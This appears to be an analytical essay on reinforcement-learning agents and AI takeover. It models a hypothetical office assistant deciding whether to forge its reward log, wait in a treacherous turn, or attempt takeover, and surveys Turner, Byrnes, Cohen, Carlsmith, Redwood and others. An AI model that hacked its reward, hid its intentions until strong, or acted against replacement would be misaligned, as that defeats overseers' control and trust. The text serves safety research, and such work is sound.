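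Running faster is a more promising option for the assistant. Suppose it discounts by steps and can make its loop run a thousand times faster while the log keeps supplying a 1 at every step. The operator works no faster than before, so a risk of 0.1% per step falls to about one in a million, and the value of the signal rises from 91 to 99.99. With γ = 0.99, the next 500 steps contain more than 99% of the return. If the assistant completes those steps in a second, what the operator may do tomorrow has very little effect on its return.

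The agent never reaches the end of its horizon, because the horizon moves forward with each step, but it only ever looks about a second ahead. A clock hack could therefore make a far-sighted agent short-sighted in calendar time and greatly weaken its motive for conflict. This doesn't happen if the agent discounts by calendar time, because running faster then doesn't shorten its horizon.

A brief hack could plausibly be enough for an agent that counts only reward from the current episode. The forged 1 has to stay in the log only until the training software reads it, and whatever the operator does afterwards does not reduce the reward the agent counts. An agent with γ = 0.3 also has little reason to secure the signal, because even at q = 5%, perfect security would raise its return by only 0.03. *Superintelligence 12* notes that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil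 make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable.

An agent that accepts any plan it considers good enough could also be content with a brief or partial hack. One reader of the reading-group post cites Herbert Simon's observation that people "satisfice" in this way instead of optimising. An assistant satisfied with an expected return of 90 would stop strengthening its defences at q = 0.1%, where the signal is worth 91. A pure reinforcement learning agent has no such stopping point, so with a long horizon it would keep looking for safe ways to lower q.

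### Arel's inescapable conflict

Itamar Arel, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, reached a similarly bleak conclusion through a different argument in *Reward-Driven Learning and the Threat of an Adversarial Artificial General Intelligence Singularity*. He suggested that combining deep learning with reinforcement learning might lead to artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level intelligence in a machine. He wrote that one could argue that a devastating conflict with humanity is inescapable if people allow such a system to evolve.

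Arel explained why in a later chapter, which William Rapaport quotes in his reply in *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012). Arel's agent seeks positive surprises, meaning rewards better than it expected. Once a bonus arrives regularly, it becomes the norm and satisfies the agent less, so the agent has to keep striving for more. Arel regards this process as unbounded and therefore dangerous.

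Such an agent differs from the pure agent, which would be content with a reward of 1 at every step. Its striving might still be bounded if the reward had a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 1 and the agent's expectation moves a tenth of the way towards each reward it receives. If the expectation starts at 0.7, the agent's surprises can add up to at most 3 as the expectation rises towards 1. Letting the reward drop and then recover would not help, because the disappointments on the way down would cancel out the pleasant surprises on the way back up. Arel's argument needs a reward that can go on rising, or an agent that can reset its own expectations.

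Rapaport accepts that artificial general intelligence is coming but denies that it must lead to conflict. He says that people also try to maximise their wellbeing and sometimes endanger humanity, but they have devised ways to reduce the danger and could give some of these to machines. He thinks a machine with general intelligence would have to use language and reason consciously. If people can reason with it, they can hope to collaborate and negotiate with it instead of competing.

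The comparison with people is weak if the machine is a pure reinforcement learning agent, because most people want many things besides reward. Talking to the assistant would not make it care about the operator, but negotiation could still work if each side had something to offer. If the firm could credibly promise to limit interference to 0.01% per step, the captured signal would be worth 99, and the assistant would need a 99% chance of success to prefer a takeover. The assistant would no longer find the offer attractive if it became almost certain to win or doubted that the firm would keep its word.

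### Thorstad on power-seeking in general

Many arguments about AI risk start from instrumental convergence, the broader claim that capable agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this claim is too weak to support a prediction of catastrophe. For that, a wide range of agents would have to seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

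He then examines a well-known 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent moves between states that each carry a reward, and those rewards can be shuffled among the states. Under most shuffles, the agent does best to move somewhere that leaves it more options. "Most" here means that at least as many shuffles favour this as favour the reverse. Shutdown is a state that leads only back to itself, so most shuffles favour avoiding it.

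Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and that an agent whose goal was to save the whales would also want to keep its options open. He also proposes a variation, Dreamland, that replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour entering it. Designers could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then counting states was also a poor way to predict how it would treat shutdown.

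His last objection is that shuffling rewards tells us little about any actual agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those numbers swapped could exist, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person. The same goes for an AI system with a reasonable capacity to learn values.

These are good objections to a claim about most goals, but they have less force against the argument about captured signals, which doesn't rely on counting possible rewards. A pure agent wants to keep its signal because losing it means a lower return, and it has none of the other values that restrain Thorstad at the bank. Thorstad concludes that arguments about power-seeking need substantive assumptions about what agents want. The assumption that an agent values only its return is very substantive, and anyone who applies the argument to a real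 system has to defend it.

Thorstad offers some evidence that current systems are different. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence against the idea that the machine would be too literal-minded to understand what people mean. It is only weak evidence about whether the machine is a reward maximiser, because a pure reinforcement learning agent trained on human approval would also have good reason to give that answer.

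## Hacking at once, waiting, or attempting takeover early

An agent that could tamper with its reward might work honestly until it had a better chance of keeping control of it. The takeover thresholds worked out so far left out this option and applied to an agent that had already captured its reward signal. This section considers the office assistant while it is still working honestly, has not touched the score log, and can choose when to act, if ever.

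An "early" takeover attempt can mean one made soon or one made while the chance of success is low. An extremely capable agent might attempt takeover on its first day with a 99% chance of success, which is soon but carries little risk of failure. An agent that had worked honestly for ten years might try with a 25% chance the night before the firm was due to replace it. When early takeover means a gamble by an agent that could have waited to grow stronger, "early" refers to the low chance of success. Most attempts with a 25% chance would fail, which would give people a warning they would never get from a more patient agent.

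### The treacherous turn

Agents with goals other than reward can also have a reason to wait. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom called the general case the treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. The reasoning applies to almost any goal that people would object to. If the assistant wanted to fill the world with paperclips, it would make very few by starting while the firm could still shut it down, so it would draft contracts for the time being. A pure reinforcement learning agent would draft the same contracts to get reward, both now and later.

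A loyal assistant and one biding its time could both do a thousand jobs well, so the operator could not tell them apart from those jobs alone. The assistant had the same difficulty when it had two explanations of its scores and both predicted the same score in every case it had seen.

The treacherous turn argument doesn't specify how strong an agent must be before it attempts takeover. An agent that loses nothing by waiting can wait until it is almost certain to succeed, but one that expects to be shut down or replaced next month can't wait that long.

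### Three options for the office assistant

Suppose the assistant receives an average reward of 0.6 per job for honest work, and would receive 1 per job if it permanently secured its reward signal. If it attempts a takeover and fails, it is shut down and receives 0 from then on. Its discount factor γ is 0.99. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real system.

In this example, if the assistant forges the log now, the operator notices after ten jobs and shuts it down. The hack is then worth 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹, or about 9.6. Working honestly forever is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.99) = 60. A takeover that was certain to succeed would be worth 100, so one that succeeds with probability p is worth 100p. The assistant therefore leaves the log alone, and it attempts takeover only if p is above 60%.

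The case against hacking at once depends on the hack being short-lived and on what the operator does when she discovers it. A forged log that was sure to survive 92 jobs would be worth slightly more than honest work, even if shutdown followed. If the operator only corrected the log and sent the assistant back to work, the ten-job hack would be worth 9.6 plus 54.3 for the honest work afterwards, or about 64. The assistant would then hack at once and, given the chance, do it again. The operator could prevent this without shutting the assistant down, because eight unrewarded jobs after each hack would be enough to make hacking worth less than honest work.

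### The replacement hazard

Honest work is worth 60 only if the assistant expects to go on doing it. Software firms often replace their products, and even an assistant that behaves perfectly may be replaced by a better one. The chance of this per job, the replacement hazard, lowers the value of honest work just as the risk of interference lowered the value of a captured signal. At a 2% hazard, honest work is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.99 × 0.98), or about 20. The assistant now prefers a takeover attempt to honest work if the chance of success is above about 20%, although it is treated no worse and takeover is no easier. A cruder hack would also be enough, since a forged log that was sure to last 23 jobs would now beat honest work. Once the hazard passes about 5.3% per job, even the ten-job hack is worth more than honest work.

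*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) analyses a similar choice. In its model, the agent earns the same reward before and after takeover, so its only motive is to escape the risk of shutdown. Takeover always succeeds, but it uses up a step and carries a one-off penalty. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, staying cooperative is worth about 50.25 steps of reward, and takeover is worth 99 minus the penalty. The agent would therefore give up as much as 48.75 steps of reward to escape that risk. If the penalty were zero, any agent with γ above about 0.91 would choose takeover at the same level of risk.

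Saklakov also argues that if people can see that the agent would gain by fighting, they have a reason to shut it down first, and the agent can see that too. Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible unless the agent would lose by fighting. Each side's reason to act first could strengthen the other's. If the office assistant's nervous owners raised the hazard from 2% to 5%, for example, its threshold for a takeover attempt would fall from 20% to about 10%.

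But if an assistant needs a long time to become dangerous, frequent replacement will also usually remove it before then. With a 2% chance of replacement at each job, only about 36% of assistants would survive 50 jobs, and with a 5% chance, only about 8% would. The drawback is that any assistant that does get an opening will act on it even at lower odds of success.

### Waiting for better odds

Saklakov's agent confronts people immediately or never. It gains nothing by waiting because Saklakov assumes that the risk of shutdown and the agent's losses from takeover stay constant. Saklakov concedes in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if waiting made the agent more likely to succeed. Waiting probably would have that effect for a system that is still improving.

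Suppose the assistant expects its chance of success to reach 90% if it waits 50 jobs. If there is no risk of replacement, waiting yields about 23.7 from honest work in the meantime, plus 0.99⁵⁰ × 90, or about 54.5, from the later attempt, for a total of about 78. Acting now is worth more only if the chance of success is already above 78%, well over the 60% at which takeover starts to beat honest work.

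With the 2% hazard, the honest work in the meantime is worth 15.7. The later attempt is worth only 19.8, because the assistant will probably not survive to make it. Waiting is now worth about 36 in total, so the assistant acts at once if its chance of success is above 36%.

The table gives both thresholds for three discount factors.

| Discount factor γ | Hazard per job | Value of honest work for good | Takeover now beats honest work for good above | Takeover now beats waiting 50 jobs above |
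|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 6 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 5.1 | 51% | 51% |
| 0.99 | 0 | 60 | 60% | 78% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 20 | 20% | 36% |
| 0.999 | 0 | 600 | 60% | 89% |
| 0.999 | 2% | 29 | 3% | 33% |

Far-sighted agents are not always more dangerous. Without a hazard, the assistant with γ = 0.999 holds out for better odds than the one with γ = 0.99, because it discounts the delay very little. With the hazard, the more far-sighted assistant would rather take a 3% chance than do honest work forever, because so much of the future it values is at risk, but it still prefers to wait unless the chance is above 33%.

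Between the two thresholds, the assistant stays peaceful only because it expects to grow stronger. With γ = 0.99, a 2% hazard and a 30% chance of success, it waits. If it then learned that the firm was about to cap its capabilities for good, so that its odds would never improve, it would attack. The cap might still be a good idea, since a 30% chance of takeover is better than a 90% chance, but announcing it would be dangerous.

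The length of the wait also matters. An assistant with a 70% chance today would wait up to 109 jobs for a 90% chance if there were no hazard, but no more than 11 if the hazard were 2%.

Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, objects that Saklakov's constants would change over time. A system that still relied on human factories and power plants would lose a lot by fighting early. If it cooperated instead, it could gradually build a machine-run industrial base away from Earth that no one could switch off, which would lower its risk of shutdown without a war. Potapov argues that early cooperation may therefore be better even for an agent with no goodwill towards people, though he admits that people might be unable to commit to cooperating.

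He leaves the argument qualitative, but the office example gives a rough sense of its size. If the 2% risk of replacement per job lasts for 50 jobs and then disappears, honest work is worth about 29 instead of 20, so the threshold for takeover rises from 20% to 29%. The rise is modest because most assistants would be replaced before reaching safety. The losses from an early fight would raise the threshold further.

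All these thresholds apply to the agent's own estimate of its chance of success. An assistant that estimated 40% when the true chance was 5% would attack at once under the 2% hazard, and would almost certainly lose.

### When takeover takes time

So far, a successful takeover has given the assistant reward from the first step. In practice, the assistant would probably have to neglect its jobs for a while. Suppose a takeover involves 20 steps without reward before the secured signal provides any.

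For an assistant with γ = 0.9 and no hazard, success is then worth 0.9²⁰ × 10, or about 1.2, against 6 for honest work, so it never attempts takeover, even if it is certain to win. With γ = 0.99, success is worth about 82, and the assistant needs a chance of success of about 73% instead of 60%. Below γ ≈ 0.975, the reward lost over the 20 steps is greater than the later gain from a secured signal. The 2% hazard lowers the threshold for γ = 0.99 to about 25%, but the assistant with γ = 0.9 still does not attempt takeover, because honest work is still worth 5.1 to it.

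The timing changes again if the horizon ends sharply. Suppose the assistant weighs every reward equally through job 100 and ignores all rewards after that. At the start, a successful takeover yields a total reward of 80 and honest work yields 60, so takeover needs a 75% chance of success to match honest work. By the halfway point, both would yield 30, and from then on takeover can't do better than honest work. Waiting 50 jobs for a 90% chance of success therefore doesn't help this assistant. When ten jobs remain, however, the crude hack that lasts ten jobs yields 10, compared with 6 for honest work, and the assistant ignores any later losses. So it works honestly for 90 jobs and then openly forges the log.

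Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects something similar of trained systems that aim only at reward in the current episode. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that the current episode is such a system's only chance to seize power for its own ends, and that it may not care what happens to it after it has rewarded itself. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that people will therefore probably notice its misbehaviour early. Both pieces are openly speculative, and both say that developers who train against the misbehaviour they catch may end up with a more patient system.

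### What a successor is worth

The replacement hazard lowered the assistant's threshold because replacement was worth nothing to it. The scores of the firm's next assistant, however good, would not add to the first assistant's return.

An agent with a goal in the world may not mind being replaced. Suppose an assistant wants the firm's accounts to be accurate and doesn't care who keeps them. On the same scale as before, its goal scores 0.6 per job under the firm's control and 1 after a takeover. If its successor will care about accurate accounts just as much, it loses nothing by being replaced. The hazard of replacement then no longer affects its choice, and the thresholds return to 60% against honest work and 78% against waiting. It might even prefer to leave any takeover to its successor, which would presumably be more capable. Bostrom imagined a system that lets its programmers terminate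 it because it expects them to give the next version a similar goal.

The contrast weakens when the world-valuing agent doubts that its successor will share its goal. If it sees a 50% chance that the successor will, and expects any later successors to have the same goal as the first, cooperation is worth about 40 and the threshold is 40%. If it is sure that the successor will want something else, the threshold is 20%, the same as for the pure agent. A successor that actively worked against its goal would be worse for it than having no successor, and would push the threshold below the pure agent's. A successor with different goals is a realistic case, since developers who retrain a system because they dislike its goals are deliberately creating one.

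It can also fail if a successor's success would bring the agent reward. A pure agent might count as its own any reward that reaches a particular register or a copy with the same weights, in which case some successors would earn reward on its behalf. Another AI might also promise it reward later. Redwood Research describes an ambitious AI system promising reward to others in exchange for help with a takeover. The promise would be credible because the winner would need almost none of its resources to keep it. For the assistant with a 2% hazard, honest work is worth 20, so a rival that offered a secured signal would only need to persuade it that there was more than a 20% chance that the rival would both win and keep its word. The pure agent would gain nothing from its successor's success as such, but it could still help bring about that success in exchange for reward.

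### Cheaply satisfied systems

Stephen Omohundro made an early case for instrumental convergence, describing what he called "basic AI drives". Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replied that these drives are less threatening in a system that might beat humanity but can't be confident of it. Such a system is less likely to win, and so has less motive to fight. Its choice depends on how its prospects under cooperation compare with its prospects if aggression succeeds and if it fails. Shulman suggested that if we can't build reliably safe systems, we could at least build ones whose demands are easy to satisfy, and credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what they get by cooperating and what they could get by winning.

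A pure reinforcement learning agent seems like an ideal candidate because its reward has a ceiling and a high number takes no effort to type. The next table shows how likely takeover must be to succeed before the office assistant (γ = 0.99) prefers it to honest work, again assuming that takeover yields its reward immediately.

| Average reward for cooperating | With a 2% replacement hazard | With no hazard |
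|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 27% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 32% | 95% |
| 1 | 34% | Never |

Shulman's argument holds up well when the assistant's position is secure, but when it isn't, higher rewards do little to deter takeover. Raising the reward from 0.6 to the maximum increases the chance of success the assistant needs before attempting takeover from 20% to 34%, whereas removing the hazard and leaving the reward at 0.6 increases it to 60%. For an assistant that receives 0.95 to need a 90% chance, the hazard must be no more than about one in 1,800 per job, which few software firms could guarantee.

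The developers may not have to keep the assistant in service, though, if they can keep giving it a reward of 0.95 per step after retiring it, since it would then have no reason to fear replacement. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers a system that would accept a similar arrangement, because it wants the developers to compute a training update with a reward of 1 and does not care whether they ever deploy the updated model. The developers give it that reward after every task unless they catch it undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work so that it still has a reason to try.

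Under this proposal, the system attempts takeover only if its chance of success is higher than its satiation level (the share it already gets of the best cheap outcome) multiplied by its confidence that the developers will keep providing this. At a satiation level of 0.99 and 80% confidence, the threshold is about 79%. If the system has no confidence in the developers, the threshold is zero and their generosity has no effect. Mallen also suggests finding out what a system wants by offering it choices and honouring them. He tried this on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and donated $55 to charity as a result. The model reluctantly picked the donation in one sample and refused to choose in the other, and it generally denied having hidden preferences that he could satisfy. It may have none, or it may not think it wise to admit to them.

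Satisfying a system's wants would still have two drawbacks, even if the system told the truth. It might put in less effort. The office assistant wouldn't, because it doesn't mind effort and values the bonus, but a trained system may be lazier than this ideal. More seriously, if 90% of what a system wants is easy to provide and the rest is power, providing the easy part frees it to concentrate on gaining power. Mallen thinks the risk of getting caught would at least deter it more than a system that wanted only power, since it would lose what it was being given.

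### Carlsmith's conditions for takeover-seeking

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out more fully what a rational takeover attempt requires. The AI system must be able to plan, its plans must drive its behaviour, it must be coherent enough to carry a plan through, and its search for plans must include takeover. A language model could meet the first condition but fail the second if it can write an excellent plan when asked but does not choose its own words by planning.

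To have a reason to attempt a takeover, the system must also care about some consequence of its actions, over a period long enough for the takeover to succeed and benefit it. Someone who only wants a coffee in the next five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a month. The pure agent cares about a consequence by definition, because its reward depends on its actions. Whether it cares over a long enough period depends on its horizon, as in the example of the assistant with γ = 0.9.

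Even a system that meets all these conditions needs an incentive. Carlsmith lists five factors, and the office example has a counterpart for each.

| Factor | In the office example |
|---|---|
| How satisfying the best peaceful option is | Honest work, worth 60, or 20 with the hazard |
| How attractive the world after a successful takeover is | A secured signal, worth 100 |
| How much the system dislikes the means it would have to use | Nothing, unless they cost it reward |
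| How likely success is | p |
| How bad failure would be | Shutdown, worth 0 |

In the model, the chance of success an assistant needs before attempting takeover also depends on its inhibitions and on what happens if it fails. If an assistant disliked deceiving and hurting people enough to take 30 off the value of a successful takeover, then with no hazard it would need a chance of about 86% instead of 60%. The pure agent has no such inhibitions, but it has something to lose if it fails. If the firm responded to a failed takeover by retraining it lightly and giving it back a career worth 30, its threshold would fall from 60% to 43%.

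Carlsmith separated the factors to show how much the traditional argument for AI takeover relies on the assumption that the system could take over very easily and by many different routes. If success is nearly certain, the risk of failure hardly matters, and even the slightest preference for the world after takeover is enough to motivate an attempt. Having many routes also lets the system find one that its inhibitions don't rule out. All five factors matter when success is only likely. Cohen's assumption about winnable games also leaves an agent with little reason to wait, so the question of timing applies mainly to weaker systems.

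### Paying a risk-averse agent

Carlsmith's factors also suggest changing the system's attitude to risk. The pure agent is risk-neutral in its return, so it values a 50% chance of 100 the same as a certain 50. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AI systems to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power. Such systems would, for instance, prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Developers would then pay them for their work, so a system with unintended goals would have something to lose by rebelling.

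The difference in price is enormous. A system that is neutral about risk in resources, and has an even chance of seizing the universe, will cooperate only in exchange for more than half the universe. Forethought compares it with one whose utility for a wealth of w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Suppose the system's utility from having x dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01x), which can never exceed 1. If rebellion has an even chance of success and failure yields nothing, rebelling is worth at most 0.5. If the system thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will honour a promised payment of x dollars, it cooperates when 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) is greater than 0.5, and $394 is enough. If it discounts future payments at 10% a year, that is equivalent to about 10 cents a day, paid indefinitely.

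Forethought does not recommend making systems as risk-averse as possible, because one that is too timid would steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it rather than take a 51% chance of $394. Risk aversion could also be much lower. A system 10,000 times less risk-averse would cost $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for superhuman labour.

The office assistant's reward already has a ceiling, so its demands fall far short of the whole universe, but aversion to risk would still make a difference. If it valued a return of G at 1 − e^(−0.05G), it would no longer strictly be a pure reinforcement learning agent, but its threshold for takeover would rise from 60% to about 96% without a replacement hazard. With the 2% hazard, staying in its job is also risky, so the threshold would be only about 55%, up from 20%. This increase is larger than the firm could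 get by giving the original assistant full marks.

Training would have to produce this attitude to risk, at least roughly, in a system whose other goals had gone wrong. Forethought is cautiously optimistic that it could, arguing that risk aversion is a broad target and easy to reward accurately.

The proposal also works only if the system trusts the firm enough to think payment more likely than a successful takeover. If it gives itself a 50% chance of winning and the firm a 49% chance of paying, no offer is large enough, because even unlimited wealth has a utility of only 1. The same is true at 99% and 98%. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful systems may be too confident of winning to take any deal, and hopes instead to make deals with the less powerful systems that come first, including earlier versions from the same training run. Those versions might suspect that an apparent chance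 to take over was a test, and they could help with safety research in return for payment.

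## Whether reinforcement training produces an agent that wants reward

The office assistant's choices so far have followed from the assumption that it values only its return. Developers cannot directly specify what a neural network values. They use reward to adjust the network during training, and the trained network may want reward, may want good contracts, or may have nothing that deserves to be called a goal.

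### What a policy-gradient update changes

The policy of a modern agent is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters, written θ. In a situation s, the network gives each possible action a a probability π(a | s). In policy-gradient training, the assistant does a job, and the training software then adjusts the parameters for each action it took:

θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | s)

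Here G is the return that followed the action, and α is the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustment. The last term is the direction of parameter change that makes the action more probable. Actions that led to high returns therefore become more likely in similar situations.

Suppose a single parameter, θ, determines what the assistant does when a program fails a test. It repairs the program with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), and otherwise hard-codes the answer that the test expects. At first θ is 0, so the two are equally likely. The assistant repairs the program and scores 0.8. The last term of the update is one minus the probability of a repair, or 0.5, so with α = 1, θ rises to 0.4 and the probability of a repair rises to 60%. Most training software first subtracts a baseline, such as the average return, so that below-average actions become less likely. With a baseline of 0.7,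 the score of 0.8 would raise the probability only to about 51%, and a score of 0.3 would lower it to 45%.

The training software uses the reward of 0.8 in its calculations, but the network never has to process that number. The assistant can therefore improve without representing reward at all. In the extreme case, it could memorise a good action for every training job. Some designs also train a network to predict returns and let it share layers with the policy. The policy can get information about reward that way, but it can have this information without wanting reward.

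The update can strengthen only what the assistant does. If the assistant would edit the score log once in a million jobs, there is a 90% chance that 100,000 training jobs will include no edits to reinforce. A pure reinforcement learning agent can work out from its model of the office that editing the log would increase its reward, even if it has never edited the log before.

### Turner's argument

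In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reinforcement training will not generally produce an agent that mainly wants reward. He called an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. A high-scoring assistant may or may not meet this definition. One could test it by offering a choice between leaving a contract unwritten with a recorded reward of 1 and writing a good contract with a recorded reward of 0.

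Turner suggested replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" suggests pleasure. In his example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each press, the robot's network was processing information about rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen habits of spotting rubbish and carrying it to the bin. Later, the robot becomes clever enough to understand that pressing the button itself would make it more inclined to press it again. A robot that wants tidy rooms has a reason to avoid this, because a robot devoted to the button would stop tidying.

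An obvious objection is that training selects policies that get high reward. Turner replied that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours wanting red objects just as strongly as wanting reward. Similarly, evolution selected for the spread of genes, yet people mostly want other things. Turner's reply defeats the claim that selection guarantees a reward optimiser, but it doesn't show that training favours wanting red objects over wanting reward, since both would earn the same score.

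Textbooks also contain proofs that certain learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest possible reward. Turner answered that the conditions for these proofs don't hold in the real world. They require the agent to try every action, but a robot that did so even once would soon destroy itself, and a sensible learner doesn't explore that way. He accepted that AIXI would wirehead, but saw no reason to think that trained networks approach AIXI in the limit. He also expected capable agents to want reward as a secondary goal, as some people do.

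### Agents that plan

In a note added in 2023, Turner limits his essay to policy-gradient methods without an explicit model of the world. Steven Byrnes had already considered agents that plan, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. Such an agent learns to predict both the world and its own future rewards, and acts on the plans that its predictions favour. It cannot use the real reward function to evaluate a plan it has only imagined, so it relies on learned estimates of how good things are, which Byrnes calls its desires. In this respect it differs from the pure agent, though it sounds much closer to one than an agent that doesn't plan.

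Byrnes pictures the system as a planner with a "little demon" that edits its desires. If the planner expected 10 points from something and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon makes whatever the planner was thinking about less desirable. The demon follows simple rules without understanding the desires it edits. Together, the two form a system built to maximise reward, but the planner pursues whatever the edits have taught it to like, which might include reward. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which is a wish for more reward if other things are equal, from a strong one, in which reward is all that matters. A pure reinforcement learning agent has the strong drive by definition. Byrnes thinks almost everybody has the weak drive and almost nobody the strong one, and he expects much the same of agents built like his planner and demon.

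One of his reasons is the order in which an agent learns things. Suppose the assistant predicts its score by adding the weights it gives to two signs of success, a satisfied operator and a high number in the log. After each job, training corrects the weights of whichever signs were present, in proportion to the error in the prediction. If the assistant learned about satisfaction first and gives it a weight of 0.8, the score for a good job, its predictions are already right when it discovers the log. There is no error to correct, so the log gets no weight. If it had known about both signs from the start, each would have ended up with 0.4. Psychologists call this effect blocking, and Byrnes calls it "finders keepers".

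The fault that filled the log with 1s in the earlier example would remove this protection, because any reward that followed a job the operator hated would be attributed to the log.

An agent with ordinary desires would also be unsafe around its reward mechanism. The mechanism could change what the agent's planner wants, so Byrnes expects the planner to sabotage it by default. He still advises against controlling a robot with a literal reward button. He suggests that if developers had tools to find the agent's concept of its reward signal, they might fix that concept's desirability at neutral.

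### Cohen's reply

In reply to Turner, Cohen again used the example of a series of unfamiliar video games, in which an agent has to find out what earns points to perform well. His critics answered that people do this by starting with ideas about what counts as success and then revising them. Cohen responded that when reward measures success, looking for the causes of success is the same behaviour as looking for the causes of reward. He added that an agent that had found this strategy useful in games would at least consider it elsewhere.

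Cohen also thinks we can analyse an agent's behaviour without knowing what it ultimately wants. For example, we can predict what would happen if Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, even if we don't know why he would try. Similarly, Cohen argues, if an agent tries to maximise its score because it enjoys winning, we can analyse its behaviour just as we would if it valued the score for its own sake.

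A commenter on his argument gave the example of a monk who realises that narcotics would feel better than any meditation but refuses them because they would change what he cares about. The monk can form good hypotheses about reward, as Cohen's first assumption requires, but he doesn't test them by taking the drugs. Whenever training offered a chance to tamper with reward, a policy that refused would lose to one that accepted. But developers try to keep such chances out of training, so training may never penalize an assistant for refusing. Underlying motives matter in exactly these untested cases, because an agent that enjoys winning and one that values the score itself would act differently if the score were available without a win.

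Turner and Cohen agree about AIXI. Turner's essay also allows that a trained agent might want control of its reward button, if only to stop people from using it to change the agent's values. They disagree about whether a very capable policy must track where its reward comes from. They also disagree about whether a policy that does so in an unfamiliar game would still do so while drafting a contract, and abandon the contract to get the reward. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes two meanings of "goal": a measure of success that shapes an agent through feedback, and a state that the agent acts to bring about. Reward is plainly a goal in the first sense, but Turner denies that it generally becomes one in the second.

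### Prediction before reinforcement

Today's language models are not pure reinforcement learning agents, because developers first train them to predict text and only then reinforce their answers and actions with scores from people, programs or other models. A model therefore has most of its concepts, and many habits imitated from human writers, before it receives its first reward.

This history supports Turner in one way, because reinforcement adjusts an existing character instead of building one from scratch. But it undermines his argument that the robot would think about reward too late for those thoughts to become central, since it would care about rubbish long before it understood the button. A language model has already read about reinforcement learning before the training begins. In a note added in 2025, Turner acknowledged that he had missed this, and that reinforcement might well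 strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. Blocking also gives less protection if the assistant knows about scores from its first job, because it has no chance to start valuing the operator's satisfaction before it learns about scores.

Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce one spontaneously. He has said that a published result would prove him wrong if it showed a trained system choosing reward over the task more than 70% of the time in a variety of settings, and trying to influence the reward signal itself. The result would not count if developers had told the system to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so.

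### Which patterns survive training

In December 2025, Mallen proposed the behavioural selection model, which asks which patterns of thought would keep themselves in place through training. He restated it in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. The model is a causal graph, in which each node is something that a pattern's actions could bring about and each arrow leads from a cause to its effect. For the office assistant, a simplified version would be:

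actions → tests pass and the operator is satisfied → reward → return → influence in deployment → long-term power

A pattern has influence in deployment if it still drives the system's behaviour once the system is in use. We should expect to find the patterns whose actions in training do most to give them this influence. Mallen describes three broad candidates, and the table shows how each would handle a test that the assistant can pass most easily by hard-coding the answer.

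| Pattern | What it aims at | Why it hard-codes the answer in training | What it does in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of habits, or "kludge" | Many things that tended to bring reward, such as passing tests and pleasing the operator | Hard-coding is one of its habits | Follows the same habits, whether or not they suit the new situation |
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, influence in deployment, or something between them | A pass brings a higher score | Looks for new ways to get what it seeks |
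| Schemer | A long-term goal that needs power | A low score could lead training to replace it | Seeks power for its goal |

All three patterns take the same action, so they receive the same reward and the same update. An observer therefore cannot tell from an agent's score whether it is a reward-seeker, which is a fitness-seeker that aims at reward in particular. The rewards and updates are exactly equal only when each pattern behaves as well as possible in training. A mixture of habits that mishandled one kind of job would score lower and receive different updates.

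Other pressures could favor one motivation over another. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have one goal that applies to every task, so every kind of task can reinforce it. A schemer also has to keep checking whether a high score still serves its plan. In training it always does, so the checking never changes the schemer's behavior. Mallen, writing for Redwood Research, suggests that this unused reasoning might fade, leaving a fitness-seeker.

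*Physics of RL* models how reward-seeking competes with skills that suit one kind of task. Let p be the share of attempts in which the system reasons about how to get reward. If R is its average reward on those attempts and L its average on the others, its expected reward is pR + (1 − p)L. Training raises p as long as R is greater than L. But L also rises as the system gets better at the task without reasoning about reward, and it may reach R before reward-seeking becomes common. More varied training favours reward-seeking if reasoning about reward carries over between kinds of task, while skill at one kind, such as contracts, helps little with another, such as ledgers.

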